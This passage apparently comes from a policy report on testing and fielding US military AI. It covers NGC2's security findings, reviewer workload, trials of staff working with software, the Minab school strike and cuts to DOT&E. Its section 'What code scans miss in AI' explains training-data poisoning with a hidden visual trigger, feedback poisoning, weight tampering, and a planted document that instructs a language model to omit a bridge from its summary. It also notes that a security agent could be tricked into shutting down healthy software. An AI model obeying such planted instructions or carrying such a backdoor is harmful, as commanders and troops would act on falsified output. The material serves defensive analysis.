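Finally, testers should write down every remaining flaw, what contains it, who is responsible for it and when it will be reviewed. The authorising official needs this record to decide whether to accept the residual risk. After the leak, however, Michael Obadal, the Army's under secretary, said, "Writing a memo is not how we're going to do business," and he wanted officials to raise such concerns in discussion. Discussion may well get a flaw fixed sooner, but testers who join the programme months later need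 a written record to know what to retest.

### Six hundred findings and one reviewer

The three applications with over 200 findings each had more than 600 in total. A reviewer who checks 20 a day, at about 24 minutes each, needs 30 working days, or six weeks, to determine which findings are real. Repairing the flaws takes additional time.

NGC2 was moving much faster. Chiulli signed the memo on Friday 5 September, and by Tuesday 16 September the division's gunners had fired live with the prototype. One reviewer could have assessed 120 of the 600 findings in the six working days between, so five reviewers could have assessed them all. It isn't publicly known how many reviewers the Army had, or whether the three applications played any part in the firing.

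The exercises then settled into a cycle, which Zach Kramer of Anduril described as planning, developing for three weeks and taking the result into the field. Suppose the platform has 40 applications and each cycle brings an update to every one, with ten new findings per update. A reviewer who handles 20 findings a day would need 20 days for these 400 findings but has only 15 working days before the next update. A single reviewer would therefore fall further behind every cycle. Two would keep up and have time for 200 older findings per cycle, so they would clear a backlog of 600 in three cycles.

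Software can shorten the list by grouping findings that share a cause, since one outdated component may account for dozens. AI tools can also dismiss findings that look harmless, but if a tool dismisses a real flaw, no one will see it. Testers should therefore check a random sample of the dismissed findings. If they check 100 of 500 dismissed findings and none is real, they can be 95% confident only that no more than 13 of the 500 are.

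### Daily scans, red teams and a quarantine

The Army has tried to reduce the workload by automating more of it. In November 2025 Joseph Welch, the official leading NGC2, said that the Army could bring a new capability into its approved environment within days rather than the usual period of nearly a year, according to a transcript in the U.S. Army's *Next Generation Command and Control* (2025). Federal News Network's *DoD Modernization Exchange 2026* (2026) describes the Army's wider use of continuous authorisation, in which officials approve a team's process for building, checking and releasing software, and the team can then release updates without seeking a new approval each time. Garciga said that one team had cut its delivery time from 30–45 days to about a week. Another releases code for cyber defence every day with little human review. This works well if the automated checks are good,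 but if they miss one kind of flaw, they will miss it in every release.

People who attack the system can find problems that automated checks miss. Eleven cyber red teams, which play enemy hackers, attacked the 4th Infantry Division during the Ivy Mass exercise in May 2026. They probed gaps in its network and spoofed Wi-Fi passwords, Breaking Defense (2026) reported. Brigadier General Michael Kaloostian, who directed the attacks, said he had never seen a larger test of this kind in 28 years in the Army. The aim was to identify and correct vulnerabilities, according to the U.S. Army's *Ivy Mass exercises NGC2 at division scale*. The public accounts don't include how many attempts succeeded.

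GAO's independent audit, *Army Modernization* (2026), focuses on whether the Army knows what NGC2 will cost and when units will receive it, rather than on security. It does mention that the Army's test command wrote detailed evaluation reports after several exercises. The command's report on an event in January and February 2026 still listed a review of system vulnerabilities as future work. This suggests that the test command had not finished its own security review, though someone may have scanned the software since Chiulli's memo. GAO also notes that the Army considered the Anduril prototype a low technical risk because it continued earlier work, which has little to do with how well the prototype would resist an attack.

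The programme kept growing in the meantime. In June 2026 the Army chose Anduril to lead the common data baseline that all versions of NGC2 would share, with Palantir and Raft as partners, according to the U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026). Lockheed Martin had developed a rival version with the 25th Infantry Division and now had to implement Anduril's product in that division. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that soldiers tried more than 90 technologies at a desert exercise in July, and that officials said some would go no further but did not name them. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the Army rejected any of them for poor security. In October Anduril received its contract for up to $1.8 billion, and nine application makers received their awards. Their applications will run on the common baseline, so there will be more third-party code to assess and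 more software at risk if the baseline has a flaw.

By August 2026 Army officials described security arrangements very different from those in Chiulli's memo. They told Axios that security teams scanned software continuously, as it joined the platform and while soldiers used it, and that the Army had excluded vendors that could not meet its requirements. Army Cyber Command had been assessing the platform's defences for a year. During recent testing, monitoring tools had detected unusual behaviour in one application and automatically quarantined it while investigators checked whether an attacker had compromised it.

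The quarantine is the best public evidence of improvement. In September 2025 Chiulli could not see what users were doing, and less than a year later the Army had tools that could at least monitor what an application was doing and act on it. But the officer who described the incident did not say what the investigators concluded, so the tools may have caught an attack, a red team's exercise or an ordinary software fault. It is also not known how many false alarms they raise. In battle, a false alarm could cut off the application that a gun crew needs to fire. An army should therefore test quarantine by counting both the attacks it misses and the healthy applications it shuts down. It should also decide in advance which applications need a person's approval before the system isolates them.

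### Whether the process worked

Defenders of the programme can say the case went as it should. An official with the authority to object found serious flaws seven weeks into the contract, ten months before the prototype's main test. Finding them later would have cost more. Major General Patrick Ellis, who commands the 4th Infantry Division, told Axios that building the whole system first and then taking it apart for security scans "would take forever." The memo does not seem to have harmed Chiulli's career. Perez, of the trade publication MeriTalk, reported that Garciga left his post in May 2026, and the U.S. Army has listed Chiulli as acting CIO.

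Chiulli's own words about a rush are part of the case that security came second to speed. The applications were already on the platform when he complained that nobody had assessed them. If Luckey is right that Lattice already had the missing features, the team could have used them from the start. Calling the system a prototype is also a weak defence, because Chiulli warned that users could misuse classified information, and a leak from a prototype does as much harm as a leak from a finished system.

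Some senior officials have since discouraged public criticism and warned against delay. Obadal told companies that taking complaints about NGC2 to Congress was a "non-starter" and to bring their concerns to the Army instead, according to Breaking Defense's *Army official to industry*. He had some reason to be wary, since a company that criticises a rival's software may simply want the contract, but its engineers may also be among the few outsiders able to recognise a flaw. In July 2026 Dan Driscoll, the Army secretary, said that the greatest risk to national defence was moving too slowly, according to the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026). The Brennan Center for Justice's *The Business of Military AI* argues that vendors have also gained influence over how the military tests and oversees their products.

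The public record shows that Chiulli's review caught the flaws early in the project, as the defenders say, but only after the applications were on the platform, which supports the critics. If Welch's account is accurate, the Army now assesses each application before it joins the platform, as the memo called for. There is much less evidence that the original flaws are gone. An auditor could settle most of this by comparing when the Army finished assessing each application with when that application joined the platform, and by checking the retest results for the 25 high-severity flaws.

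### What code scans miss in AI

Even a perfect code scan would miss some attacks on AI, because a model's behaviour also depends on its training data, weights and inputs. At the second NGC2 exercise, for example, the division spent a week training a model to recognise wrecked vehicles on the firing range as tanks, so that a drone sighting would generate a fire mission. This was a sensible way to practise, but it shows that someone who controls the training examples can change what the software treats as a target without altering its code.

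An attacker can poison the training data by deliberately adding mislabelled examples, such as pictures of missile launchers with a certain painted pattern, all labelled as lorries. The model would still perform well on ordinary test images and would miss only launchers that carry the pattern. Testers are unlikely to include that pattern by chance, so the army also needs to control who can add or label examples and record who did.

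Poisoning can continue after the army fields the model. Welch said that the actions soldiers take on the software's recommendations are a form of training. An enemy who captured a soldier's account could reject correct detections and confirm false ones, and the model might learn from both. Without a log of users' actions, which the September prototype lacked, the army could not work out which feedback was false and remove its effects.

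An attacker can also tamper with a finished model by replacing its file or changing some of its weights. Some model files can contain ordinary program code that runs when the software opens them, and a scan may detect it. A code scan can't detect altered weights, because they are only different numbers. The usual protection is a digital fingerprint, a short value calculated from the whole file that changes if any part of the file does. The platform can compare this fingerprint with that of the approved version every time it loads the model. This does not help if the attacker changed the model before the army approved it. Only testing the model's behaviour could then reveal the problem.

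Language models are also vulnerable because they receive their instructions and the material they are working on as one stream of text. An enemy could leave a document for troops to capture, containing an instruction to omit a certain bridge from the model's summary. A code scan cannot find this instruction because the document arrives long after the scan. Filters catch some hidden instructions, but the enemy can keep rewording them. Limiting what the model can do is more reliable. An AI agent that can only read reports cannot issue an order, whatever instructions a document contains. The agent should also be unable to open anything that its user cannot. On the prototype that Chiulli examined, every user could open everything, so this last rule would have achieved nothing.

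Through Project Griffin, the Army wants AI agents to help defend its networks by reading sensor data and responding automatically. Lawrence (2026), in *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs*, quoted an Army official who worried that vulnerable agents would give enemies more to attack. An agent that can quarantine applications is an especially attractive target, since an attacker who deceives it can make it shut down the Army's own software. Before an agent gets that power, testers should check whether planted instructions or faked signs of an intrusion can make it isolate a healthy application.

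## Testing staff and software together

Error rates and code scans describe only the software, but an army's decisions come from staff and software working together. A good model can make those decisions worse if staff accept its wrong answers or reject its right ones. It can also produce so many recommendations that staff approve them without checking them.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output without checking it enough, even when other evidence contradicts it. It includes overlooking a danger because the software raised no alarm. Calibrated trust means relying on a tool only as much as its performance in the current conditions justifies. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, against 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30%.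 An analyst using that version should have relied on it far less in fog than in clear weather, but could not have known this without the figures. Newer models may do much better. Richard and colleagues say more generally that people can calibrate their reliance only against a measured baseline.

### How the more accurate tool can lose

In *Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI*, Helmer, Boardman and colleagues (2024) summarise a session at a military AI summit in Seoul. They warn that a tool that is right 95% of the time may be less reliable in practice than one that is right 90% of the time if people struggle to correct the first tool's mistakes. They offer this as an illustration, without data.

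Suppose a headquarters staff working without AI misjudges 80 of 1,000 vehicle sightings. The table shows invented results for the same staff using each of two AI tools. In this example, staff who reject a wrong recommendation then find the right answer, and staff who reject a right one get the sighting wrong.

| Per 1,000 sightings | Tool that is right 95% of the time | Tool that is right 90% of the time |
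|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 50 | 100 |
| Wrong recommendations that staff catch | 10 | 70 |
| Right recommendations that staff reject | 50 | 20 |
| Errors that remain | 90 | 50 |

A headquarters using the 95%-accurate tool makes more errors than its staff made alone, and more than the tool would have made unsupervised. The 90%-accurate tool might show the evidence for each answer, so that staff can check it quickly. A buyer who compared only the two tools' accuracy would choose the wrong one.

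According to Helmer and colleagues, many military systems depend on a person to fix the machine's errors, but testers generally do not check whether people do. Testers also often ignore the chance that people will overrule the machine when it is right.

### Seventy-two seconds each

Suppose the software produces 200 recommendations an hour and four reviewers share them equally. Each reviewer gets 50 an hour, which leaves 72 seconds to read each recommendation, open the image, look for civilians nearby and decide.

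Even 72 seconds is optimistic, because reviewers have other duties and recommendations may arrive in bursts. If radio calls and handovers take 12 minutes of the hour, each recommendation gets under 58 seconds. If half the hour's recommendations arrive in the first 15 minutes, each of those gets 36 seconds. Requiring two people to check every recommendation also cuts the time to 36 seconds, unless the army adds staff.

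If the software makes 200 recommendations an hour and a proper check takes three minutes, four reviewers can check only 80 of them. The other 120 must wait, go unchecked or get a hurried look. The army would need ten reviewers to keep up, or it could limit the software to 80 recommendations an hour.

Speed has military value, and a correct decision that comes too late can also lead to deaths. Software that gathers evidence automatically may give staff more time to think about each case. People also make terrible mistakes without AI. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, and investigators blamed human error by overwhelmed sailors. A fair test therefore compares staff who have the tool with staff who face the same pressure without it.

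### A trial for staff and tool

A suitable trial would put several crews of reviewers through two simulated operations, one with the tool and one with their usual methods. Half the crews should start with the tool and half without it, so that practice does not favour either condition. Each crew needs a different scenario the second time, because it would remember the answers from the first. Testers should train crews equally well in both methods, since poor results from soldiers who first used the tool the day before may only reflect a lack of training.

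Testers then plant errors at a known rate, for example by replacing 5% of the recommendations with wrong ones. The planted errors should resemble the model's real mistakes, such as a tractor labelled as a missile launcher, because absurd ones are too easy to catch. Testers should not tell staff the rate, and should keep it fairly low because people who expect frequent mistakes look harder for them. The scenario should also include some correct but surprising recommendations, to measure how often staff reject good advice.

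In the trial, staff should receive the software's recommendations at the rate the army expects in war. Running the trial at 50, 100 and 200 recommendations an hour would show at what rate their checking begins to fail.

| Measure | How testers obtain it | A worrying result |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Share of planted errors that staff reject | Detection falls sharply as the pace rises |
| Override | Share of correct recommendations that staff reject | Staff reject right and wrong recommendations about equally often |
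| Workload | Time per case, self-reported strain, and eye tracking | Staff approve strikes without looking at the image |
| Decision quality | Scores from experts who do not know which crew had the tool | Decisions come faster but are worse than without the tool |

Approval rates alone are a poor measure of how well staff review the software's recommendations. A reviewer who approves 95% of correct recommendations but also 90% of wrong ones is barely distinguishing between them.

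A four-hour session at 200 recommendations an hour, with errors planted in 5% of them, gives four reviewers 40 errors to find. If they catch 30, the detection rate is 75%. Treating the 40 results as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of about 60% to 86%. But each reviewer saw ten of the errors, and a careless reviewer will miss many of them, so the results are not independent. With a correlation of 0.2 between one person's results, the 40 errors give about as much information as 14 independent ones, and the true rate could be from roughly 50% to 90%.

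### Many test cases, few people

AI usually needs a very large number of test cases, but for most systems testers can recruit tens of people at best. Helmer and colleagues identify this mismatch as a basic obstacle to testing staff and software together.

Showing that staff approve a dangerous error less than once in 1,000 decisions would take about 3,000 independent decisions without a failure. At 72 seconds each, four reviewers could make these in 15 hours apiece. But each would make 750 decisions, and even a small correlation of 0.05 between one person's decisions would make the 3,000 equivalent to only 78 independent ones. If sixty reviewers worked for an hour each instead, their decisions would be equivalent to about 870 independent ones. Without a failure, that would still only show an error rate below about one in 290. The army would also have to take 60 qualified people away from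 their normal jobs, and perhaps do so again after an update.

Planning tools are even harder to test, because a division's staff may need a day to produce one plan and the whole staff counts as one participant.

Testers can get around this problem by testing the model alone on thousands of cases and then showing people a sample that includes many of its real errors. If the model is wrong in 5% of cases and staff miss 60% of the errors in the sample, staff would accept wrong recommendations in about 3% of all cases. This estimate holds only if staff miss errors at the same rate when errors are rare. Simulated users could provide far more trials, but in 2024 Helmer and colleagues knew of no validated way to simulate them. Richard and colleagues left human supervision to later research partly because it requires experiments with people.

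After an update, staff who have learned where version 4.2 fails may distrust version 4.3 in the same places and miss its new weaknesses. Michael Boardman of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, one of the speakers in Seoul, said testing must therefore treat users' training and understanding as part of the system. He also said forces may have to repeat the tests quickly, even in a war zone, when conditions change.

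The audience in Seoul supported testing AI with its operators in realistic conditions. But when asked what human-centred testing consists of, more people rejected measuring human performance than accepted it. Only a fifth of them worked mainly in testing. An army could test AI with its operators by having soldiers use the software and collecting their comments, without ever counting their mistakes.

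### The Air Force's planning experiments

The US Air Force has compared human and machine planning in a series of experiments called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. In 2025 it brought military crews and software teams together in Las Vegas to solve simulated battle problems with and without AI.

After the second round, the Air Force announced that the software had answered in under ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as people working alone. It presented the result as a gain in accuracy as well as speed. In September 2025, Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force said that the software had produced ten plans in about ten seconds, while people took 16 minutes to produce three. But he said that not all of the software's plans were completely viable.

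The third round's results were much more favourable. The Air Force reported that 97% of the best software's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of those made by people working without it. Those people took about 19 minutes, and the software was up to 90% faster.

These rounds do not necessarily contradict each other, because the tasks and the software may have changed between them. The speeds suggest a change, since cutting 90% from 19 minutes leaves nearly two minutes, far longer than the ten seconds in the previous round. The 97% is also from the best of several products, so comparing it with the result for human planners in general favors the software. The percentages do not show who scored the plans, or whether the scorers knew which ones came from a machine. The human success rate of 48% is low enough to question whether the crews knew the scoring rules or had their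 usual tools.

Even if 97% of the software's plans were workable, staff would have to check them. If the software offers ten plans and each has an independent 3% chance of being unworkable, there is a 26% chance that at least one is. The most useful result for a headquarters would be how often crews chose an unworkable plan with the software and without it.

### Lost connections and whiteboards at Fort Irwin

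Field exercises reveal problems that can go unnoticed in a planning laboratory. In August 2026, reporters visited Fort Irwin in California, where the 4th Infantry Division had spent the previous week using NGC2 in a simulated battle across 1,000 square miles of desert. Soldiers used tablets to track friendly forces, vehicles and buildings.

Some soldiers temporarily lost access to parts of the platform because of connection problems, Axios reported. Others kept maps on whiteboards as a backup because they were still learning to use the tablets. The redesigned login replaced passwords, which soldiers had struggled to type in gloves. It let them log in once while other security checks ran in the background.

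The whiteboards may be a sign of calibrated trust, since it is sensible for soldiers who aren't yet sure of a new tool to keep a backup that works without a network. But maintaining two maps takes time, and the maps may not match. Testers should cut the connection without warning and measure how long the staff take to notice, how old the whiteboard's information is and how many errors they make when they return to the tablet. They should run a similar trial of the new login, because if soldiers log in only once, an enemy who captures a tablet may be able to use it. The public account doesn't say how many soldiers lost access or for how long, so readers can't judge from it how serious the problems were.

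### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) reports at least 157 dead, including 120 children. Other published totals range from 156 to at least 175.

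The Pentagon had not released the findings of its investigation by 26 November, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Most of what the public knows about the cause comes from unnamed officials, whose accounts differ.

The best-supported explanation is outdated intelligence. The United States had classified the building as an Iranian naval facility before it became a school, and an analyst flagged changes at the site in 2019. The Decoder, summarising a Los Angeles Times report, says nobody acted on the analyst's note because computer systems did not share information. Gizmodo, relying on the New York Times, traces the target label to the Defense Intelligence Agency, which passed it to US Central Command, the headquarters running the war. Investigators did not yet fully understand how the bad information had been passed on. Sources who spoke to the Washington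 Post (2026) agreed that the building was on an American target list, but disagreed about whether the list called it a factory or someone had mistaken it for an arms depot.

Other sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform had repeatedly alerted users to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials had bypassed the alerts for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). This account and the story of a note that nobody saw could both be true if the platform warned that the entry was old but did not display the analyst's reason for doubting it.

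The role of AI is the most disputed part. In March, officials told the New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error and that human error was more likely. Sources gave a similar account in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. By September, press reports described an unreleased Pentagon review that attributed a larger role to AI. The headline of IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) goes further than the article's own summary, which lists reliance on Palantir's system as one contributing factor, alongside outdated intelligence and cuts to the staff who work to prevent civilian harm.

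Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Even if it did, the software may only have repeated a wrong entry on a target list. David Petraeus, a retired general, said he believed a human had made the final decision, but human approval does not show how carefully anyone checked the target.

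Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026). A source close to Anthropic told Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic's battle with the Pentagon* that Claude did not draw up target lists. The New York Times reported that Claude did not create targets directly but helped to identify points of interest. The Decoder, however, reported that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. "Suggesting a target" could mean finding a new site, summarising a file about a known one or moving it up a list, and each of these could fail differently.

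More than 120 House Democrats asked in March whether the military had used Maven to identify the school. Lawmakers later said that an officer from outside Central Command had submitted a first version of the investigation in April and that the command had held on to it, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cited a July CNN report that the Pentagon had also delayed a separate intelligence review. In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) described a plan to withhold the findings until after the November elections. An official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school's site had been hit.

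### Records that could separate the causes

An investigator would need records from before the strike as well as the activity logs that a secure system should keep.

| Record | Question it could answer |
|---|---|
| Every version of the target entry, with the analyst's note and the date of the last check | Was the information wrong before any model used it? |
| The images available that day, and a record of who opened them | Could staff have seen that the building was a school, and did they look? |
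| Model versions, inputs, outputs and rankings | Did a model introduce an error or repeat one? |
| The wording and time of each warning, who received it and why they dismissed it | Did the person who approved the strike know that the intelligence was old? |
| The number of cases each reviewer handled, and the time spent on each | Did anyone have time for a proper check? |
| Orders about pace, required checks and staffing | Had commanders removed a safeguard? |

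With these records, investigators could run the same software twice, first with the original target entry and then with a corrected one. If the recommendation disappears after the correction, the model probably repeated bad data. If it remains, they should look for a fault in the model or in another source it used. If the software used a language model, they should repeat both runs many times. Investigators could not do this experiment if the model version or a log were missing, even if they interviewed many witnesses.

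A finding of human error would not fully explain what happened. If the platform showed one warning that day and an officer dismissed it, the officer's judgement deserves close attention. If 400 of 1,000 targets had the same warning, staff may have learned to ignore it, and the designers and commanders would share responsibility. The public record does not include the number of warnings.

*Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) places Minab in a series of mistakes that includes American strikes on a medical facility in Afghanistan in 2015 and on misidentified people there in 2021. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on preventing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such mistakes often begin with an assumption nobody challenges. AI that copies the existing process can make them happen faster. Lewis thinks the greatest risk is that nobody checks the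 results afterwards, and says militaries rarely ask vendors for features that help prevent civilian harm.

An army can test for this kind of failure before a war. In a simulated operation, testers could plant a seven-year-old target entry for a building that has since become a school, with a note about the change in a separate database and a recent image one click away. They could then count how many crews open the image, find the note or stop the strike, first with 20 targets an hour and then with 200.

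## Deciding to field the system and deciding again after each update

After testing the software and the staff who will use it, an army has to decide whether troops may rely on the system in war. Richard and colleagues point out that the person who decides is usually outside the test organisation and weighs the test evidence alongside operational need, cost and schedule. With command software, the army also has to decide again after each update, because the vendor may replace the tested version within weeks.

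### Who judges, and who signs

The vendor knows the most about the design and has the most to gain from early approval, although a public failure would cost it later sales. The programme office knows the contract and the faults found so far, but its leaders have promised a delivery date and a budget. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) reports that programmes regularly begin with optimistic assumptions about how testing will go.

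A service's test command does not run the programme, so it has less reason to excuse a fault, but it works for the same generals or admirals who want the system. *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2025) quotes William LaPlante, who ran Pentagon acquisition under President Biden, as saying the Air Force's test centre may lack "the clout" to get a problem fixed. DOT&E sits outside the services, reports to both the defence secretary and Congress, and has no programme to protect. But it bears little of the harm when its caution delays something useful, which biases it towards too much caution.

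The authorising official signs for the risk of connecting the system to a network. It is easier to lose track of who is responsible for the risk that the software misleads a commander. The testers report, the programme office recommends, and a senior official or commander orders the fielding and so accepts the remaining risk. An army should make that person sign a document that lists the known faults, the conditions of use and the evidence. The head of the programme office is a poor choice of signatory, because part of the risk may come from that office's own schedule.

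### Permission to connect and a finding that it works

An authority to operate is mainly a decision about security. DOT&E assesses whether a unit can complete its mission with the system (effectiveness), whether the system is reliable and usable enough in the field (suitability), and whether it keeps working under attack (survivability). Only survivability overlaps much with the security review.

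A system already in service can still fail one of these tests. In March 2025, DOT&E reported that a new software version for Aegis, which controls the missiles on many American warships, was unsuitable because of low reliability and availability. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) gives the results for all the systems the office could judge that year.

| DOT&E's finding | Fiscal year 2025 | Previous nine years |
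|---|---|---|
| Effective | 4 of 11 (36%) | 89 of 167 (53%) |
| Suitable | 3 of 13 (23%) | 77 of 159 (48%) |
| Survivable | 6 of 12 (50%) | 40 of 132 (30%) |

The 2025 figures cover too few systems to show a trend. With 4 successes in 11, the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 11% to 69%. Most of these systems are weapons and vehicles rather than command software. The nine-year figures are more informative. About half the systems that reached this stage fell at least partly short on effectiveness, although their developers had already tested them.

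### The cuts to independent testing

On 27 May 2025 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered DOT&E to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. The office had 94 staff before the order (Military Times, *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader*, 2025). GAO instead counted authorised civilian posts and found 126, 106 of them filled (Breaking Defense, *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns*, 2026). The order also ended the office's contractor support within a week, removing another 100 to 200 people.

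Hegseth's memo said an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of good systems to troops. It put the savings at over $300 million a year. Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, told Air & Space Forces Magazine the office was valuable but burdensome, and that reducing its scope might make some sense. According to a letter to Hegseth from two Democratic lawmakers, the Pentagon had given Congress no analysis to justify the cuts by May 2026 (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026).

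GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), which is separate from the December 2025 audit, examined the effects. The remaining staff told auditors that they had more programmes to oversee, some in unfamiliar fields. They lost access to test data for about two months because a contractor managed the database. They also had less secure office space for classified work.

DOT&E has since regained some posts, but unevenly. Its land warfare group went from 19 civilian posts to four and then, by January 2026, to five, according to GAO. That group would be the natural one to judge whether an Army system such as NGC2 helps soldiers fight. The cyber assessment group, which looks for security flaws, went from ten to five and back up to nine. The reorganisation also closed a directorate that covered space, missile defence and "net-centric" systems, which depend on sharing data over networks, according to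 Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

The number of programmes under DOT&E's oversight fell from 265 to 173 in a year. Some were removed for ordinary reasons, such as finished testing, cancellations and mergers. The middle tier of acquisition, a shortened route for prototypes and rapid fielding, is a greater concern for fast-moving software. DOT&E oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 efforts on this route in February 2026, and its staff feared that the services could use it to avoid operational tests. GAO concluded that the cuts raise the risk of troops receiving systems with undocumented faults, but it did not identify a case where this had happened.

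The public can also see less of DOT&E's work. By 31 July 2026, the office had removed its unclassified annual reports from its public website. An official said that adversaries could use AI to compile a profile of American weaknesses from the reports, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). That danger is real, since AI is good at combining scattered facts, but adversaries probably already have copies because the reports had been public for years. The Project on Government Oversight (POGO) found that direct links to the files still worked on 17 August.

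### What the annual report leaves out

The report DOT&E published in March 2026 has no chapter on NGC2 or the Maven Smart System, and neither system is on the oversight list at the back, dated 30 September 2025. DOT&E's *Publications* page links to a newer list, dated 14 May 2026, which may include either system.

Maven and NGC2 both seem to meet DOT&E's criteria, which include a high level of interest from Congress or the Pentagon and whether a system provides a critical warfighting capability. Maven was used to help direct a war, and NGC2 is the Army's main project for commanding its divisions. The Army's test command wrote reports on NGC2, but because the annual report left out both systems, Congress got no independent verdict on either from it.

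Frequent updates can lead to a narrower test, as happened with the Army's existing command-post software. In October 2023 the Army switched the program to faster, incremental development and dropped its plan for another full deployment decision. It then narrowed the planned operational test to focus on cybersecurity. DOT&E reported in July 2024 that the new version resisted attackers about as well as the old one. In July 2025 DOT&E removed the program from its oversight list because the tests needed for earlier deployment decisions were complete.

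This was reasonable under the rules, which tie a full test to a full deployment decision. But a program that releases software continuously may never reach another of these decisions, no matter how much the software changes.

### The case for moving faster

Supporters of faster fielding point to slow delivery. In June 2025 GAO found that 79 major defence programmes expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first usable version. In the meantime, soldiers fight with older equipment, and some may die as a result. Hegseth said in November 2025, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." He also announced a new acquisition system, with a memo that called for less test oversight.

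Continuous testing with soldiers can also reveal faults that engineers in an office might never notice, such as NGC2's problem with passwords and combat gloves. Army Cyber Command's commander told Axios that the command fed its security findings directly into the platform's development. A fault found during continuous testing costs less to fix than one found in a final examination, when other software already depends on the faulty part.

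GAO's December 2025 report supports much of this argument. Auditors compared the Pentagon's testing policies with the practices of leading companies, which involve testers early, test in repeated rounds, use detailed virtual copies of the product and regularly ask users for feedback. The Pentagon's software policies were closer to these practices than its policies for major weapons. GAO recommended 13 changes to the policies. The Pentagon agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one. By August 2026 it had acted on none of the 13, according to the letter from Warren and Representative Donald Norcross.

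The recommendations mean more work for testers, however, because a tester has to take part in every round. GAO also disputes that testing causes most delays. Testing often reveals that a programme was already in trouble.

A hypothetical example shows when fielding an update sooner saves lives. Suppose an update would prevent two deaths a week by tracking friendly troops better, but might contain a fault that would kill 100 people before anyone noticed. A three-day test would catch 80% of such faults, and a six-week test would catch them all. The table gives the expected deaths from delay and from faults, ignoring repair time.

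| | Fault probability 5% | Fault probability 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Field at once | 5 | 20 |
| Test for three days | 1.9 | 4.9 |
| Test for six weeks | 12 | 12 |

If faults are unlikely, the delay from a six-week test causes more deaths than the test prevents. If faults are common, fielding the system at once is the worst option. The short test does best in both cases because it removes most of the danger, and the delay causes less than one expected death. The argument for speed therefore supports quick tests much better than it supports skipping tests. The argument for speed is weaker still if the fault would not show up in three days, as with a rare error or one that depends on weeks of accumulated memory.

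Hegseth's trade also works better for some risks than for others. A failed prototype wastes money, which a country at war may accept. But when an army fields command software without knowing how often it errs, the soldiers and civilians near the target bear the risk.

### The January 2026 strategy

The Pentagon released its AI Acceleration Strategy in January 2026. It covers warfighting, intelligence and office work, according to the Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'*. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, called the Pentagon's access to these AI systems "long overdue".

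The strategy also let officials waive requirements that do not come from statute. They cannot waive DOT&E's approval of operational test plans for major programmes, which the law requires. But many of the detailed rules on testing AI, such as the one requiring test data that developers have never seen, come from Pentagon manuals, so officials can waive them. A waiver can make sense when two offices demand the same test, but it is more dangerous when no other rule requires that test.

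Jessica Tillipman's criticism of "regulation by contract" is stronger under these conditions. If officials waive an internal testing rule, a clause in the vendor's contract may be the only remaining obligation to test, and the two sides can change that clause without public debate. A safer waiver would name the official who granted it, state what evidence the army will lack as a result, and expire on a fixed date.

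### Four choices

Once an army has the evidence, it can refuse the system or field it with limits, for a fixed period or fully. Refusal is right if the system exceeds its error limits in the conditions where troops will fight, or if nobody would notice when it failed. Refusals do happen. In July 2025, the Army cancelled a project to combine eavesdropping and electronic warfare equipment on one armoured vehicle. A 2023 demonstration had revealed problems with the combination.

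A backpack version of the same equipment did better in its own demonstration, and the Army fielded an early version to selected infantry brigades. Limits of this kind suit a system that works only in some conditions or for some tasks. The vision model that confuses tractors with missile launchers under cloud might still be useful in clear weather, or for suggesting where analysts should look. Where possible, the software should enforce such limits itself, for example by checking the weather report and switching the model off in fog, because a tired officer may forget a memo that forbids its use.

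Fielding a system for a fixed period suits an urgent need when better evidence is expected. Permission ends on a set date unless someone renews it after reading the new results. Without an end date, early fielding easily becomes permanent. For instance, the Navy planned to declare a new radar-hunting missile ready for its first units in late 2026, before starting formal operational testing. It may have good military reasons, but it will be under less pressure to finish the tests once the missile is fielded.

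Full fielding makes sense when the system has met the limits set for it throughout the operating envelope, with ordinary troops using it at wartime pace. Even then, the decision covers only the version the army tested.

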